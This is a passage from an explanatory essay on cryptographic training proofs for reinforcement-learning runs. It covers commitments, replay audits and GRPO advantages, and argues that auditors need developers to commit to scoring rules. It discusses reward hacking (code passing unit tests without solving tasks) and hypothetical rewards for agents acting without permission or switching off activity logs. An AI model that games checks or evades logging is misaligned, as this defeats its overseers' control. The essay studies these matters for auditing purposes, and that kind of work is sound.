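# Reward models, critics, reference policies and human labels in proofs of reinforcement-learning training

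## Training proofs and what reinforcement learning adds to a training step

A training proof is a record of how a machine-learning model was trained, which an outside party can check. The model is a neural network, essentially a very long list of numbers called weights, and training changes those numbers in many small steps until the network does what its makers want. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model, but nobody can tell from them what data the training used, how long it lasted or what behaviour it rewarded.

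The developer trains the model and must prove how it did so, and the auditor checks the proof. Research papers usually call them the Prover and the Verifier. The auditor might be a regulator, a customer who paid a cloud company to do the training, or a rival government. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) envisions governments using training proofs to enforce rules on large training runs at home and to check one another's compliance abroad. Shavit thinks such rules could depend on the fraction of training steps that use reinforcement learning, among other properties.

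In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the next weight update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it on language models that have already learned from a large body of text, for instance to improve their mathematics or code. Training proofs were first developed for training on a dataset that exists before the run begins, but an RL run generates much of its data as it proceeds, and every step also uses numbers from other programs and models.

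### Commitments and Merkle trees

The basic tool of a training proof is the commitment, a short value that fixes an object without revealing it. Developers usually make one with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in common designs. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same one. If a developer gives an auditor the hash of a dataset in January and the dataset itself in December, the auditor can hash the dataset and compare the two strings. If they match, the dataset is character for character the one the developer held in January.

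A plain hash hides only what is hard to guess. If the committed object is a score that can only be 0 or 1, the auditor can hash both values and see which one matches. Developers prevent this by joining a long random number to the object before hashing it and revealing that number later. A commitment also doesn't show that its content is true, since a developer can hash an invented dataset as easily as a real one. It fixes the content and, if somebody outside the developer's control records when it arrived, shows that the content existed by then.

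A training run involves millions of separate items, and an auditor will want to open a few of them without receiving the rest. A Merkle tree makes this possible with little extra data. The developer hashes each item, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, the root. The root commits the developer to every item and its position in the list. To open one item, the developer sends it along with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the auditor recomputes the path up to the root. With about a million items, the path has twenty hashes, or 640 bytes. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests using a Merkle tree so that a developer need reveal only the data that the auditor has to see.

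The order of events matters as much as the hashing. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the developer posts its Merkle commitments to a blockchain before a random draw decides which parts of the run the auditors will open. A developer who knew the draw beforehand could do those parts honestly and cheat on the others.

### The training transcript

The developer commits to a training transcript, which Shavit defines as three collections, {M, D, W}. M is the metadata needed to reproduce the run, including the settings, the random seed and the loss function (the formula whose value training tries to minimise). D is the training data, batch by batch, in the order of use. W is a series of weight checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Many runs use an optimiser such as Adam, which carries running averages from one step to the next, so their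 checkpoints must include those averages too.

In ordinary training, the loss function is a small part of M. It is a short formula that depends on the model's output and the next word in the data. RL replaces this formula with a quantity that may depend on several other neural networks, and much of what follows comes from this change.

Shavit uses the term Proof-of-Training-Transcript for the task of showing that a reported transcript is the original one. In the proposed system, software built into each AI chip occasionally hashes the weights in the chip's memory, and the developer must later produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The developer can keep the contents private by first reporting only hashes of the transcript. The data and weights then go into a "trusted cluster", an isolated set of machines that both the developer and the verifier trust. The cluster checks them against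 the hashes, reruns parts of the training and reports whether everything passed.

### Replaying segments of a run

The rerunning comes from an earlier scheme, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was designed to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check work that a developer has outsourced. The developer saves the weights every *k* steps and logs which data points each step used, a hash of those data points, and the settings. The auditor picks a saved checkpoint, loads the matching data, reruns the same *k* steps and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a tolerance δ.

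The tolerance is necessary because the same computation gives slightly different results on different chips, and even on repeated runs of one chip. Computer arithmetic rounds, so the total depends on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps, then trained it again from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models, the two runs ended 0.955 apart. When they replayed single steps, each from the recorded weights, the error was 0.001. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations reduced the whole-run error only to 0.569 and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. An auditor therefore has to check short segments. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021),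 a blog post on the scheme by the same researchers, puts δ at about a hundredth of the distance between independent models.

To save computation, Jia and colleagues had the auditor replay only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that forgeries would contain big jumps. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that a forger can exploit this rule to steer the auditor towards segments the forger has chosen. They also argued that nobody can yet prove any choice of the tolerance δ sound, because no one has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training. Later schemes prevent the steering by drawing segments at random, but they still set the tolerance by experiment. Su and colleagues compare gradients (the directions in which each step pushes the weights) instead of the weights themselves.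 In their tests no attack succeeded against this method, whereas an adaptive attack beat Proof-of-Learning and two other older methods in at least one setting each. This is good evidence that the method resists the attacks they tried, but it doesn't prove that the tolerance is sound.

Jia and colleagues also check where the run began. If the developer claims to have started from random weights, the auditor runs a statistical test on them. For ResNet-20, about seven training steps were enough to make the weights fail the test. If the developer started from an already trained model, that model needs its own proof, and so does any model before it, which the paper calls a chain of trust. RL on a language model nearly always needs such a chain, because the run starts from a model already trained on text. A proof that covered only the RL stage would leave out most of the data that shaped the weights.

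### Uniqueness and faithfulness

Proof-of-Learning guards against a thief who has the final weights and wants to produce a proof for less than the cost of training. An auditor enforcing rules faces a better-equipped opponent, a developer who trained the model, holds the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than the original cost to hide it. Choi and colleagues designed Proof-of-Training-Data to guard against this opponent. A Proof-of-Training-Data is any protocol that lets a developer convince an auditor which data produced a set of weights, and in their scheme it must meet two conditions.

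*Uniqueness* means that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would yield the same final weights through honest training. *Faithfulness* means that the auditor can detect a sequence of checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced. A developer breaks faithfulness by reporting points on a straight line between some earlier weights and the final ones as checkpoints, because no training produced them. Breaking uniqueness is subtler because every reported step replays correctly. The developer has picked the data or the starting point so that the steps arrive at weights that were actually produced another way. In the crudest case, the developer simply declares that the run started at the final weights.

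To check faithfulness, Choi and colleagues combine replay with a test that takes less computation. They found that a language model briefly memorises what it has just trained on, so its loss on a stretch of data drops most at the checkpoint right after that stretch. In GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights trained on 8.8 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), the auditor could detect this pattern using 1% of the data. They report that these tests take 1.3% as much computation as the training. The paper acknowledges that the test cannot reveal undisclosed extra data, because the auditor has no copy of that data to test. Replay can reveal it if the auditor replays an affected segment, but may miss a modest addition in a few segments.

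The defence of uniqueness is what matters most for RL. A developer who knows the current weights can craft a batch of data whose gradient pushes them in almost any chosen direction. Choi and colleagues prevent this by making the data come before the weights. The developer hashes every data point, joins the hashes to a small random number and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

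Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the data points, ∘ joins strings end to end and r is the random number. The value s is the seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one data point reshuffles the whole order. A forger cannot tailor an example to a particular moment in the run, because while writing it, the forger cannot know when it will be used in training or what the weights will be by then.

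### One reinforcement-learning update

In RL, the model being trained is called the policy. At the start of an update, the policy receives a batch of prompts and writes several answers, or rollouts, to each. If the task allows tools, a rollout also contains the tool calls and their results. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trains a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. The model writes eight attempts per prompt, which differ because it draws each token at random from its own probabilities. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) also uses eight rollouts per prompt, at temperature 1.0, which leaves those probabilities unchanged. It generates rollouts with vLLM and trains with PyTorch. The policy may have changed by the time an update uses a rollout, so the literature distinguishes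 it from the behaviour policy, the version that wrote the text.

Next, each attempt gets a score, which can come from a checker (a program such as an answer matcher or a set of tests), a reward model (a network trained to output a score), a grader model (a general language model with instructions to mark the answer) or a person. The Dafny run made an estimated 199,662 calls to its checker, and it gave partial credit to programs that built successfully but failed verification. In *Honesty Is a Race*, the checker sorts each attempt into one of four outcomes, such as a valid proof or an invalid refutation, and a table assigns a reward to each outcome. Editing that table changes what the model learns, even if the checker stays the same.

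The trainer then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, to get the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than expected. A common baseline for language models is the average score of all the rollouts for the same prompt. If two of eight rollouts score 1 and six score 0, the baseline is 0.25, so the successes have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures have −0.25. Other systems use a critic, a second network that learns during the run to predict the score. Many runs also add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of a fixed reference policy, often the model before RL began. The KL divergence is the average, over text that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that text to the reference policy's.

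All of this comes together in the policy gradient, the direction in which the update pushes the weights:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢₜ ∇log π(yᵢₜ) − β ∇KL(π ‖ π₀)

The sums run over the N rollouts and over the tokens in each. π(yᵢₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to token *t* of rollout *i*, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and ∇log π(yᵢₜ) is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely. Aᵢₜ is the advantage, the score rᵢ minus the baseline bᵢₜ. The ratio ρᵢₜ = π(yᵢₜ) / μ(yᵢₜ), where μ is the behaviour policy, corrects for changes in the policy since the rollout was sampled. It equals 1 when the policy has not changed, and many trainers limit how far it can move from 1. π₀ is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimiser then moves the weights a small distance along g.

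Set every ρ and every A to 1, set β to 0 and take the tokens from a dataset, and the formula turns into an ordinary step of language-model training. What RL adds to a transcript is whatever supplies the other values:

| Input to one update | What supplies it | Present in a fixed-dataset step? |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights and optimiser state | The previous update | Yes |
| Learning rate and similar settings | The run's configuration | Yes |
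| Prompts | A prompt dataset, in an order that the seed can determine | Yes, within the training text |
| Tokens yᵢₜ of each rollout | The behaviour policy, its sampling settings and its random draws; tools and environments for any replies | No, the dataset already holds the text |
| Probabilities μ(yᵢₜ) | The behaviour policy, as the sampling software records them or the trainer recomputes them | No |
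| Score rᵢ | A checker, reward model, grader model or person | No |
| Baseline bᵢₜ | The critic, or an average over other rollouts | No |
| Probabilities π₀(yᵢₜ) | The reference policy | No |
| Coefficient β and the limit on ρ | The configuration, although some systems adjust β during the run | No |

Some objects affect the update indirectly. Preference labels, which record people's judgements about which of two responses is better, have no row of their own because they are usually used to train the reward model, and only the reward model's score enters the formula.

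### Where the 2023 schemes stop

Shavit suggests that developers commit to their settings and data at the start of a run. The chip would log a hash of the commitment before it logs any weights, so that a developer could not later make up data to suit the recorded weights. But Shavit says it is "not obvious how to extend this approach" to online RL, where nobody can know the training data ahead of time. Choi and colleagues say outright that their protocol does not apply to online learning, RL, or schemes that train several models together, because the data are unknown in advance and the uniqueness defence cannot work. They leave the online case for future research.

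The exclusion covers RL because the uniqueness defence depends on fixing the data before the weights exist, and in RL the current weights generate the data. A run with a critic also falls under the second part of the exclusion, since the policy and the critic train at the same time. A run that uses a checker and a group average avoids the second part, but its rollouts are still unknown in advance.

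Choi and colleagues cover one case that resembles RL, which they call batch-online. A developer receives one dataset after another, trains on each before seeing the next, and makes a new seed from each. A round of rollouts may not qualify as one of these datasets, because the method requires each dataset to be large enough that the developer cannot try out all the orderings, and the seed fixes only which data points fall between which checkpoints. When a whole round goes into a single update, the gradient is an average over all the rollouts, so their order makes no difference and the seed does not constrain the developer. The memorisation test also has a problem in RL. It looks for text that the model has just become better at predicting, but in the example above six of the eight rollouts pushed the model the other way. Choi and colleagues did not try the test on RL, so how much of the signal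 would survive is unknown.

A narrow search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no training proof that lifts the exclusion, though one may exist. The scheme of Su and colleagues targets post-training, where developers now do most of their RL, but it requires the model's owner to publish the full dataset before the work starts.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, come closer. Their software runs alongside the training program and writes a signed record of each step, covering the weights, the optimiser state and the data batch, with each record chained to the one before. It also replays a random sample of steps, 1% in their main tests. On a language model with about two billion weights, this made training take at most 1.19 times as long. The software commits to each batch when training reaches it, so the data need not exist before the run starts, which removes the obstacle that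 stopped the 2023 papers. Because the software runs on the developer's machines, the scheme assumes that the developer cannot forge or tamper with its protected core. Liu and Sharma say that their method works for any self-contained update function, and an RL update would qualify if its batch included the rollouts, scores and baselines. The record would then show that the trainer had used those inputs correctly, but not where they came from. Their reported experiments cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, on plain text.

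Two other papers keep hashed records of RL runs and claim much less for them. *FSPO* (2026) trains language models with GRPO, a widely used RL method that takes its baseline from the group average. It publishes digests of its configuration and receipts from its task evaluators, so that readers can trace the reported results to particular files. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) puts every environment step and optimiser update into a hash chain, which breaks if anyone edits an entry afterwards. Its study covers two environments and eight random seeds. The paper states that the chain does not certify the original training process and cannot show that the logger was honest during training.

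## Which objects need a commitment, and why replaying the gradient step is not enough

An auditor who holds an accurate record of a reinforcement-learning run can replay any update in it and confirm the arithmetic. That doesn't tell the auditor what the run rewarded, because the arithmetic never uses that information. The argument runs as follows:

1. A policy update uses the tokens of each rollout, the current weights, the run's settings and a number that weights each token, the advantage. If the run has a KL penalty, the update also uses the reference policy's probabilities.
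2. Replay takes these inputs from the transcript, repeats the update and compares the new weights with the recorded ones.
3. Different scoring rules can give the same advantages on the same rollouts.
4. So if the transcript holds advantages as bare numbers, replay succeeds whichever rule produced them. It also succeeds if somebody made the numbers up.
5. Auditors often want to know which rule it was.

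### The inputs to a replayed step

The loss function that trainers use bears out the first premise. For one group of rollouts under GRPO, *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives it as

L = −(1 / Σᵢ|oᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ) Âᵢ)

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout *i*, Âᵢ is its advantage, and the clip function keeps the probability ratio ρᵢₜ close to 1. Nothing in the formula depends on the task, so a developer could use the same loss code to reward correct proofs or successful break-ins.

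More precise replay would not help. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), Xia, Xu and Wang tested replay on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples. Using deterministic arithmetic, they reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, which removes the need for a tolerance. Their replay also caught the faults they planted: a false loss, a false size for a weight change, and skipped updates.

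Replay could catch these because the loss and the size of the change can both be computed from the saved weights and the batch. An advantage can't be checked this way because it is part of the batch, so the auditor's software uses the recorded value. Xia and colleagues' scheme does not cover harmful data that the provider has openly committed to, and an invented advantage would fall under the same exclusion.

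A cryptographic proof of the update would have the same gap. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. These proofs show that a legitimate path of gradient updates leads from a public starting model to the released one, under settings and data that the developer committed to. If the advantages of an RL run were among the private inputs, such a proof would establish only that some set of advantages produces these weights.

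### Four completions and three scoring rules

Suppose a developer is training an agent to handle customer accounts. Given a prompt to correct an error in an invoice, the policy writes four completions. In two, the agent corrects the invoice immediately. In the other two, it asks the customer for permission, misreads the reply and changes the wrong line.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the formula as

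Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ, with σ = √((1/G) Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)² + ε)

where G is the number of rollouts in the group, r̄ is their average score and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A rule that gives 1 for a correct invoice and 0 otherwise produces the scores 1, 0, 0, 1. The average is 0.5 and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. A rule that gives 10 for a correct invoice and 2 for a wrong one has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, and the advantages come out the same. So do those of a rule that gives 1 for acting without asking.

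| Completion | Invoice correct? | Asked first? | Score for "correct", 1 or 0 | Score for "correct", 10 or 2 | Score for "acted without asking" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1 | 10 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 1 | 10 | 1 | +1 |

The update is identical in all three cases, and replay would confirm it in all three. Some trainers divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the standard deviation, which makes the advantages ±0.87, again the same for every rule. The constant ε makes the advantages depend slightly on the scale of the scores. If ε is a millionth, the first rule's advantages are 0.999998 and the second rule's are 0.99999997. But a developer could hide the scale by rounding the numbers, and ε does not help distinguish "correct" from "acted without asking", since both rules give scores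 of 1 and 0.

Normalising also discards whether the group did well or badly, so a group of four failures and a group of four successes both get advantages of zero. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) proposes a training method for prompts on which every attempt fails, because the policy gets no gradient from those prompts.

Within this one group, the developer's choice of rule made no difference to the model. Under either rule, the update made both correct invoices and unauthorised changes more likely. But the choice matters over the rest of the run. Suppose another prompt gets two completions, one that asks first and gets the invoice right, and one that acts at once and gets it wrong. The "correct" rule gives them advantages of +1 and −1, and the "acted without asking" rule gives −1 and +1. If a developer trained with the second rule and reports the first, the recorded advantages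 for this prompt contradict the report. Nobody will notice this unless they score the completions again, which replaying the gradient step doesn't do.

This kind of divergence is common in practice because stronger checks often cost too much to run on every rollout. Developers train instead on cheap checks such as unit tests, which a policy can learn to pass without solving the task. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how to spend a limited number of stronger checks in GRPO. The two checks give matching scores to honest solutions and different scores to gamed ones, so the advantage on a gamed solution depends on which check scored it. The paper adds up the advantage that remains on gamed solutions in a fixed sample from the start of each run. The sign of this total correctly predicted whether training would suppress the gaming in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 that the researchers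 had registered in advance. The source of the scores therefore had a large effect on the trained model.

### Inferring the rule from the record

If the transcript includes the rollouts as well as the advantages, an auditor could read the completions and try to work out what the high-scoring ones have in common. Developers do something similar to debug their own runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends logging every rollout in full, with the score for each component of the reward and flags for particular behaviours. It explains that a score alone doesn't show how the model earned it, and that a full log lets developers investigate new questions about old runs.

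Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far such inference can go in principle. They treat a source of data as a function *f* that takes a reward function R and returns the data an observer would see. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can separate the two reward functions. What the observer wants to compute is another function, *g*. The data are enough for that purpose if, for every pair of reward functions,

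f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The same condition applies to an audit. Let *f* be what the transcript contains and *g* the answer to the auditor's question. In the invoice example, the log of advantages is the same for all three rules. If the question is whether the run rewarded correct invoices, "1 or 0" and "10 or 2" get the same answer, so the ambiguity between them is harmless. "Acted without asking" gets a different answer, so the log is not enough. Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous. Testing the finished model therefore cannot resolve the ambiguity, because the final weights depend on the rule only through the advantages and the rollouts. Two rules that agreed on every rollout of a run would have led to the same weights.

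According to one of the paper's theorems, even an observer who knows the exact total reward of every course of events possible in the training environment cannot fully determine the reward rule, for two reasons. First, the rule can include potential shaping, which adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, with the amounts adjusted for the discount on later rewards. These amounts cancel over the whole episode, so they don't affect the total. Second, the rule can assign any reward to events that cannot occur in the training environment. For example, if that environment has no activity log, the observer cannot detect a bonus for switching one off.

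Potential shaping is mostly harmless, since it never changes which behaviour is best. The bonus for switching off the log also didn't affect this run's weights, but an auditor would want to know about it if the developer planned to reuse the rule in an environment with a log. A further theorem shows that if the same action has different consequences in a new environment, rules that were indistinguishable in the old one can assign any reward there. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, which is realistic for agents that use tools.

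These theorems concern idealised environments with a finite number of states, and most of them assume unlimited data. An auditor of a language model has only the rollouts the policy happened to produce, so the real ambiguity is larger. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources of data are good enough for finding the best policy in the same environment, but an auditor usually wants to know what the developer rewarded. The direct way to find out is to have the developer commit to the scoring rule.

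### A three-part test

A developer can commit to almost anything, and committing to everything would bury the auditor in files. For any object in a run, three questions settle whether it needs a commitment:

1. Does it affect the weights?
2. Can somebody recompute it from what the developer has already committed to?
3. Would a different version of it change the answer to the auditor's question?

Whether an object affects the weights must be judged over the whole run. The scoring rule has no effect in a single replayed step, because the advantages are already in the batch, but a different rule used from the start would have led to different advantages and so to different weights. The same kind of object can affect the weights in one run and not in another. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies GRPO with a KL penalty, so the reference policy affects every update. *The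 Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) also uses GRPO but sets β to 0, which removes the penalty, so a commitment to the reference policy would add nothing. The critic also matters only in some runs, since PPO, an older RL method, uses one and GRPO does not. The auditor can tell which case applies from the committed settings and code.

Objects that affect the weights are either recomputable or attested. A value is recomputable if anyone can derive it again from committed inputs. The score from a deterministic answer checker is recomputable, because the auditor can run the committed checker on the committed rollout. A value is attested if nobody can derive it again and the auditor must rely on a signature or a witness to its origin. Examples are a person's judgement that one answer is better than another and a reply that the agent got from a live website.

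The group average doesn't need a separate commitment once the scores are in the record, because it can be computed from them. An object that doesn't affect the weights doesn't need a commitment at all.

The scoring rule falls outside these categories. The developer wrote or chose it, so the auditor cannot derive it from anything else, and no witness needs to vouch for its origin. The developer commits to the rule, and the auditor tests the commitment by checking that the rule reproduces the recorded scores.

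| Object | Affects the weights? | Can somebody recompute it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule (for instance, a checker's code) | Yes | No, the developer chose it | Commit before use |
| Score from a deterministic checker | Yes | Yes, from the checker and the rollout | Recomputable: record it, and rescore a sample |
| Group average and the advantages built on it | Yes | Yes, by arithmetic from the scores | Redundant once the scores are recorded |
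| A person's preference label | Yes, usually through a reward model | No | Attested: commit on arrival, with evidence of origin |
| Reply from a live website | Yes, through the rollout | No | Attested: save the reply when it arrives |
| Reference policy when β is 0 | No | Not relevant | Redundant |

Knowing the auditor's purpose removes some of the remaining work. If the auditor only wants to know whether a run rewarded correct answers, it doesn't matter whether the rule gave them a reward of 1 or 10. What the code counts as correct does matter, so the developer has to commit to the code rather than to a description of it. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains agents to follow an organisation's rules, using a program that blocks forbidden changes. According to the program, 71 of the agent's training attempts completed the task but broke a rule. In 26 of these, the program had blocked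 a legitimate change. The paper describes a programmed reward as exact to its conditions, "not to the author's intent".

Recomputable values give an auditor much stronger evidence than attested ones. Any auditor who rescores a rollout will find out if the developer misreported its score, whereas a signature on a human label stays valid even if the person labeled carelessly. Even rescoring checks only whether the developer applied the declared rule. A proof that a committed reward model produced a score doesn't show that the model is any good, as Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VRMaaS*.

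### Fixing the scoring rule before the run

A commitment to the scoring rule constrains the scores only if the developer makes it before generating the rollouts. Suppose that a developer commits to the scores during the run but hands over the scoring program at the end. The scores from a run with 200,000 pass-or-fail results fit in 200,000 bits, about 25 kilobytes, so a program could return every score from a 25-kilobyte table without applying any rule. An auditor who reads the code would notice the table, but would probably not notice the same information inside a reward model with billions of weights that the developer had trained to reproduce the recorded scores.

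A program written before the first rollout cannot contain those answers, because the rollouts don't exist yet. This helps the auditor here, although it also kept the 2023 schemes from handling RL. Shavit's doubt about extending advance commitment to online RL concerned the training data. The developer can commit to the scoring rule on the first day because the run does not generate it. If the rule changes during the run, for instance because the developer retrains the reward model, each new version needs its own commitment before it scores anything.

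Once the developer has committed to a rule, rescoring a modest sample is a strong check. Suppose the developer secretly used another rule that disagrees with the committed one on 1% of rollouts. An auditor who rescores 300 random rollouts has a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement. If the two rules agree on every rollout, the run was the same as it would have been under the committed rule, so the developer's report is true in every way that affected the weights.

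Rescoring also limits a forger. A policy update is a sum of the gradients from individual rollouts, weighted by their advantages. A forger who can choose the advantages freely can move the policy in any direction those gradients span, which makes it easier to build a false history that ends at model weights produced some other way. If the scoring rule is fixed in advance, the forger can use only the scores that the rule gives.

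A dishonest developer could still commit to fifty scoring rules and later reveal whichever one fits the record best. In Xia and colleagues' scheme, the client and provider register one specification before training, covering the base model and the settings, and the provider includes the specification's hash in the record of every step. If the specification of an RL run included the scoring rule, every step's record would be tied to that rule, and a developer could not swap in another afterwards.

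In a more elaborate fraud, the developer first rehearses the run in secret with the real rule, keeps the rollouts and scores, and fits a respectable-looking reward model to them. The developer then commits to that reward model and repeats the run with the same random numbers, so that the policy produces the same rollouts. Bit-for-bit reproducibility makes replay precise, but it also makes this fraud easier. The run's random numbers should therefore depend on something that nobody could know before the commitment. Xia and colleagues' design uses a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times, to pick which steps to audit, although their prototype generates its random numbers locally. If the run's seed came from a beacon after the developer had committed to the scoring rule, the real run's rollouts would differ from the rehearsal's, and a reward model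 that had only memorised the rehearsal would give scores that didn't match the real rule's.

If the developer commits to the scoring rule early, the auditor can choose some questions later. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of any function of the committed data and weights. For an RL run, that function might count how often the scoring rule favoured completions that acted without asking. This would require the developer to have committed to the rule and the rollouts as well.

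### Whether the loss function already covers the reward

One could object that the 2023 definitions already require a commitment to the reward. Both Shavit and Choi et al. list the loss function in the metadata M that the developer must disclose, and the reward could be considered part of the loss.

On a generous reading of the definition, the objection is right, because M must be enough to reproduce the run, and reproducing an RL run from the start requires the scoring rule. But the definition also allows a narrower reading, which ordinary trainer code makes natural. In GRPO, the loss is the formula at the start of this section, which takes the advantage as an input. A developer could provide that formula, list the advantages in the training data D and claim to have met the definition. Every segment would replay correctly, so the check wouldn't detect the missing scoring rule.

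Shavit's definition of a false transcript has a similar gap. A transcript counts as false if its data or its hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, differ from the original's by more than a set amount. The definition doesn't specify how to measure the distance between two sets of hyperparameters. If the measure compares only learning rates and batch sizes, a run that rewarded acting without asking and a run that rewarded correct invoices could count as the same. The definitions can cover RL if they explicitly include the scoring rule in M and the scored rollouts in D. The auditor would also have to start from the rollouts and recompute the scores before replaying the gradient step.

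### Audits that only measure how much training took place

Another objection is that the auditor may not care what the run rewarded. A regulator might only want to know whether a run used more than a certain amount of computing, and a transcript with bare advantages is enough to count the update steps and estimate how much computing they used. Under the test, the developer needn't commit to a scoring rule for this kind of audit, because a different rule would not change the answer. The total must still include the computing used to generate and score the rollouts, which replaying the gradient steps does not measure.

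Some of Shavit's example rules require an auditor to do more than count. Some concern total computing or the fraction of steps that use RL, while others combine conditions, such as a cap on benchmark performance for any model that has had more than a set amount of "RL-for-code-generation". To apply that last rule, an auditor has to know whether the training rewarded code generation. The prompts alone can't establish this, because a developer can give a model programming tasks and reward it for something else, such as concealing a flaw in the code.

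Even the fraction of training steps that count as RL can depend on the scoring rule. A developer can sample rollouts, use a rule to discard the bad ones and train on the rest as an ordinary dataset. Every advantage then equals 1, and the steps replay as supervised training. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* uses its rule-checking program to select which of the agent's attempts become positive examples for fine-tuning. The program shapes the weights although no score appears in the update. An auditor who counted only the steps with varying advantages would find no reinforcement learning in such a run. To correct the count, the auditor would need a record of where the training text came from and how the developer selected it.

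## Answer checkers, unit tests and environments

Rewards are easiest to check when a program scores the rollouts, because a developer can commit to the program and an auditor can run it again. But the code alone rarely determines the score. The same checker can give a different result with another answer key, on a slower machine or on another day. Even a score that the auditor reproduces exactly may reward something other than what its name suggests.

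### How a checker turns a rollout into a number

A program that grades math problems usually extracts the final answer from the rollout, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of summing all prime numbers below 20. The model ends its solution with a boxed 77, a short search pattern extracts the number, and the program returns 1 because it matches the answer key.

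An answer checker can match characters, compare numbers within a tolerance, or compare symbolically, treating equal formulas as the same (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026). The choice affects scores. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the correct answer to a probability problem is 448/15625 and the model writes the equal value 0.028672, which gets 0 under exact matching but 1 under numeric comparison. The paper's rule-based checker, tested on 500 problems, rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

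Errors like these weaken the update. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of the wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of the correct ones. If a share p of the rollouts in a group is correct, the group's expected average score is p(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − p)ρ⁺. A correct answer scores 1 − ρ⁻ on average, so its expected advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, is

(1 − p)(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

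A perfect checker would give 1 − p, so the second factor is the share of the signal that remains. A checker that rejects a tenth of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones leaves nine tenths of the signal. This holds only if the mistakes are random. A checker that rejects every answer written as a decimal, for example, also teaches the policy to write fractions.

For code, the checker runs the policy's program on inputs with known results. In Lambert's example, the policy has to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the checker tests it on 0, 1 and 10. Some developers give a reward of 1 only if every test passes, while others give credit in proportion to the number passed. Under either rule, a function that looked up those three results in a list would get the full reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses the term "silent false positive" for a wrong answer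 that the checker accepts. A policy can find such answers without seeing the checker's code, because the rewards gradually steer it toward them.

A proof checker covers every input, but its score is more complicated. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, train models to write programs along with proofs that they meet a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. The checking software turns the program and its specification into a list of claims to prove, known as proof obligations. Nearly every early attempt fails, so a pass-or-fail score would give the policy little to learn from. Ma and colleagues therefore sort the obligations into five categories and give partial credit:

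Ω = Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ, with rⱼ = max(0, Nⱼ − eⱼ) / Nⱼ

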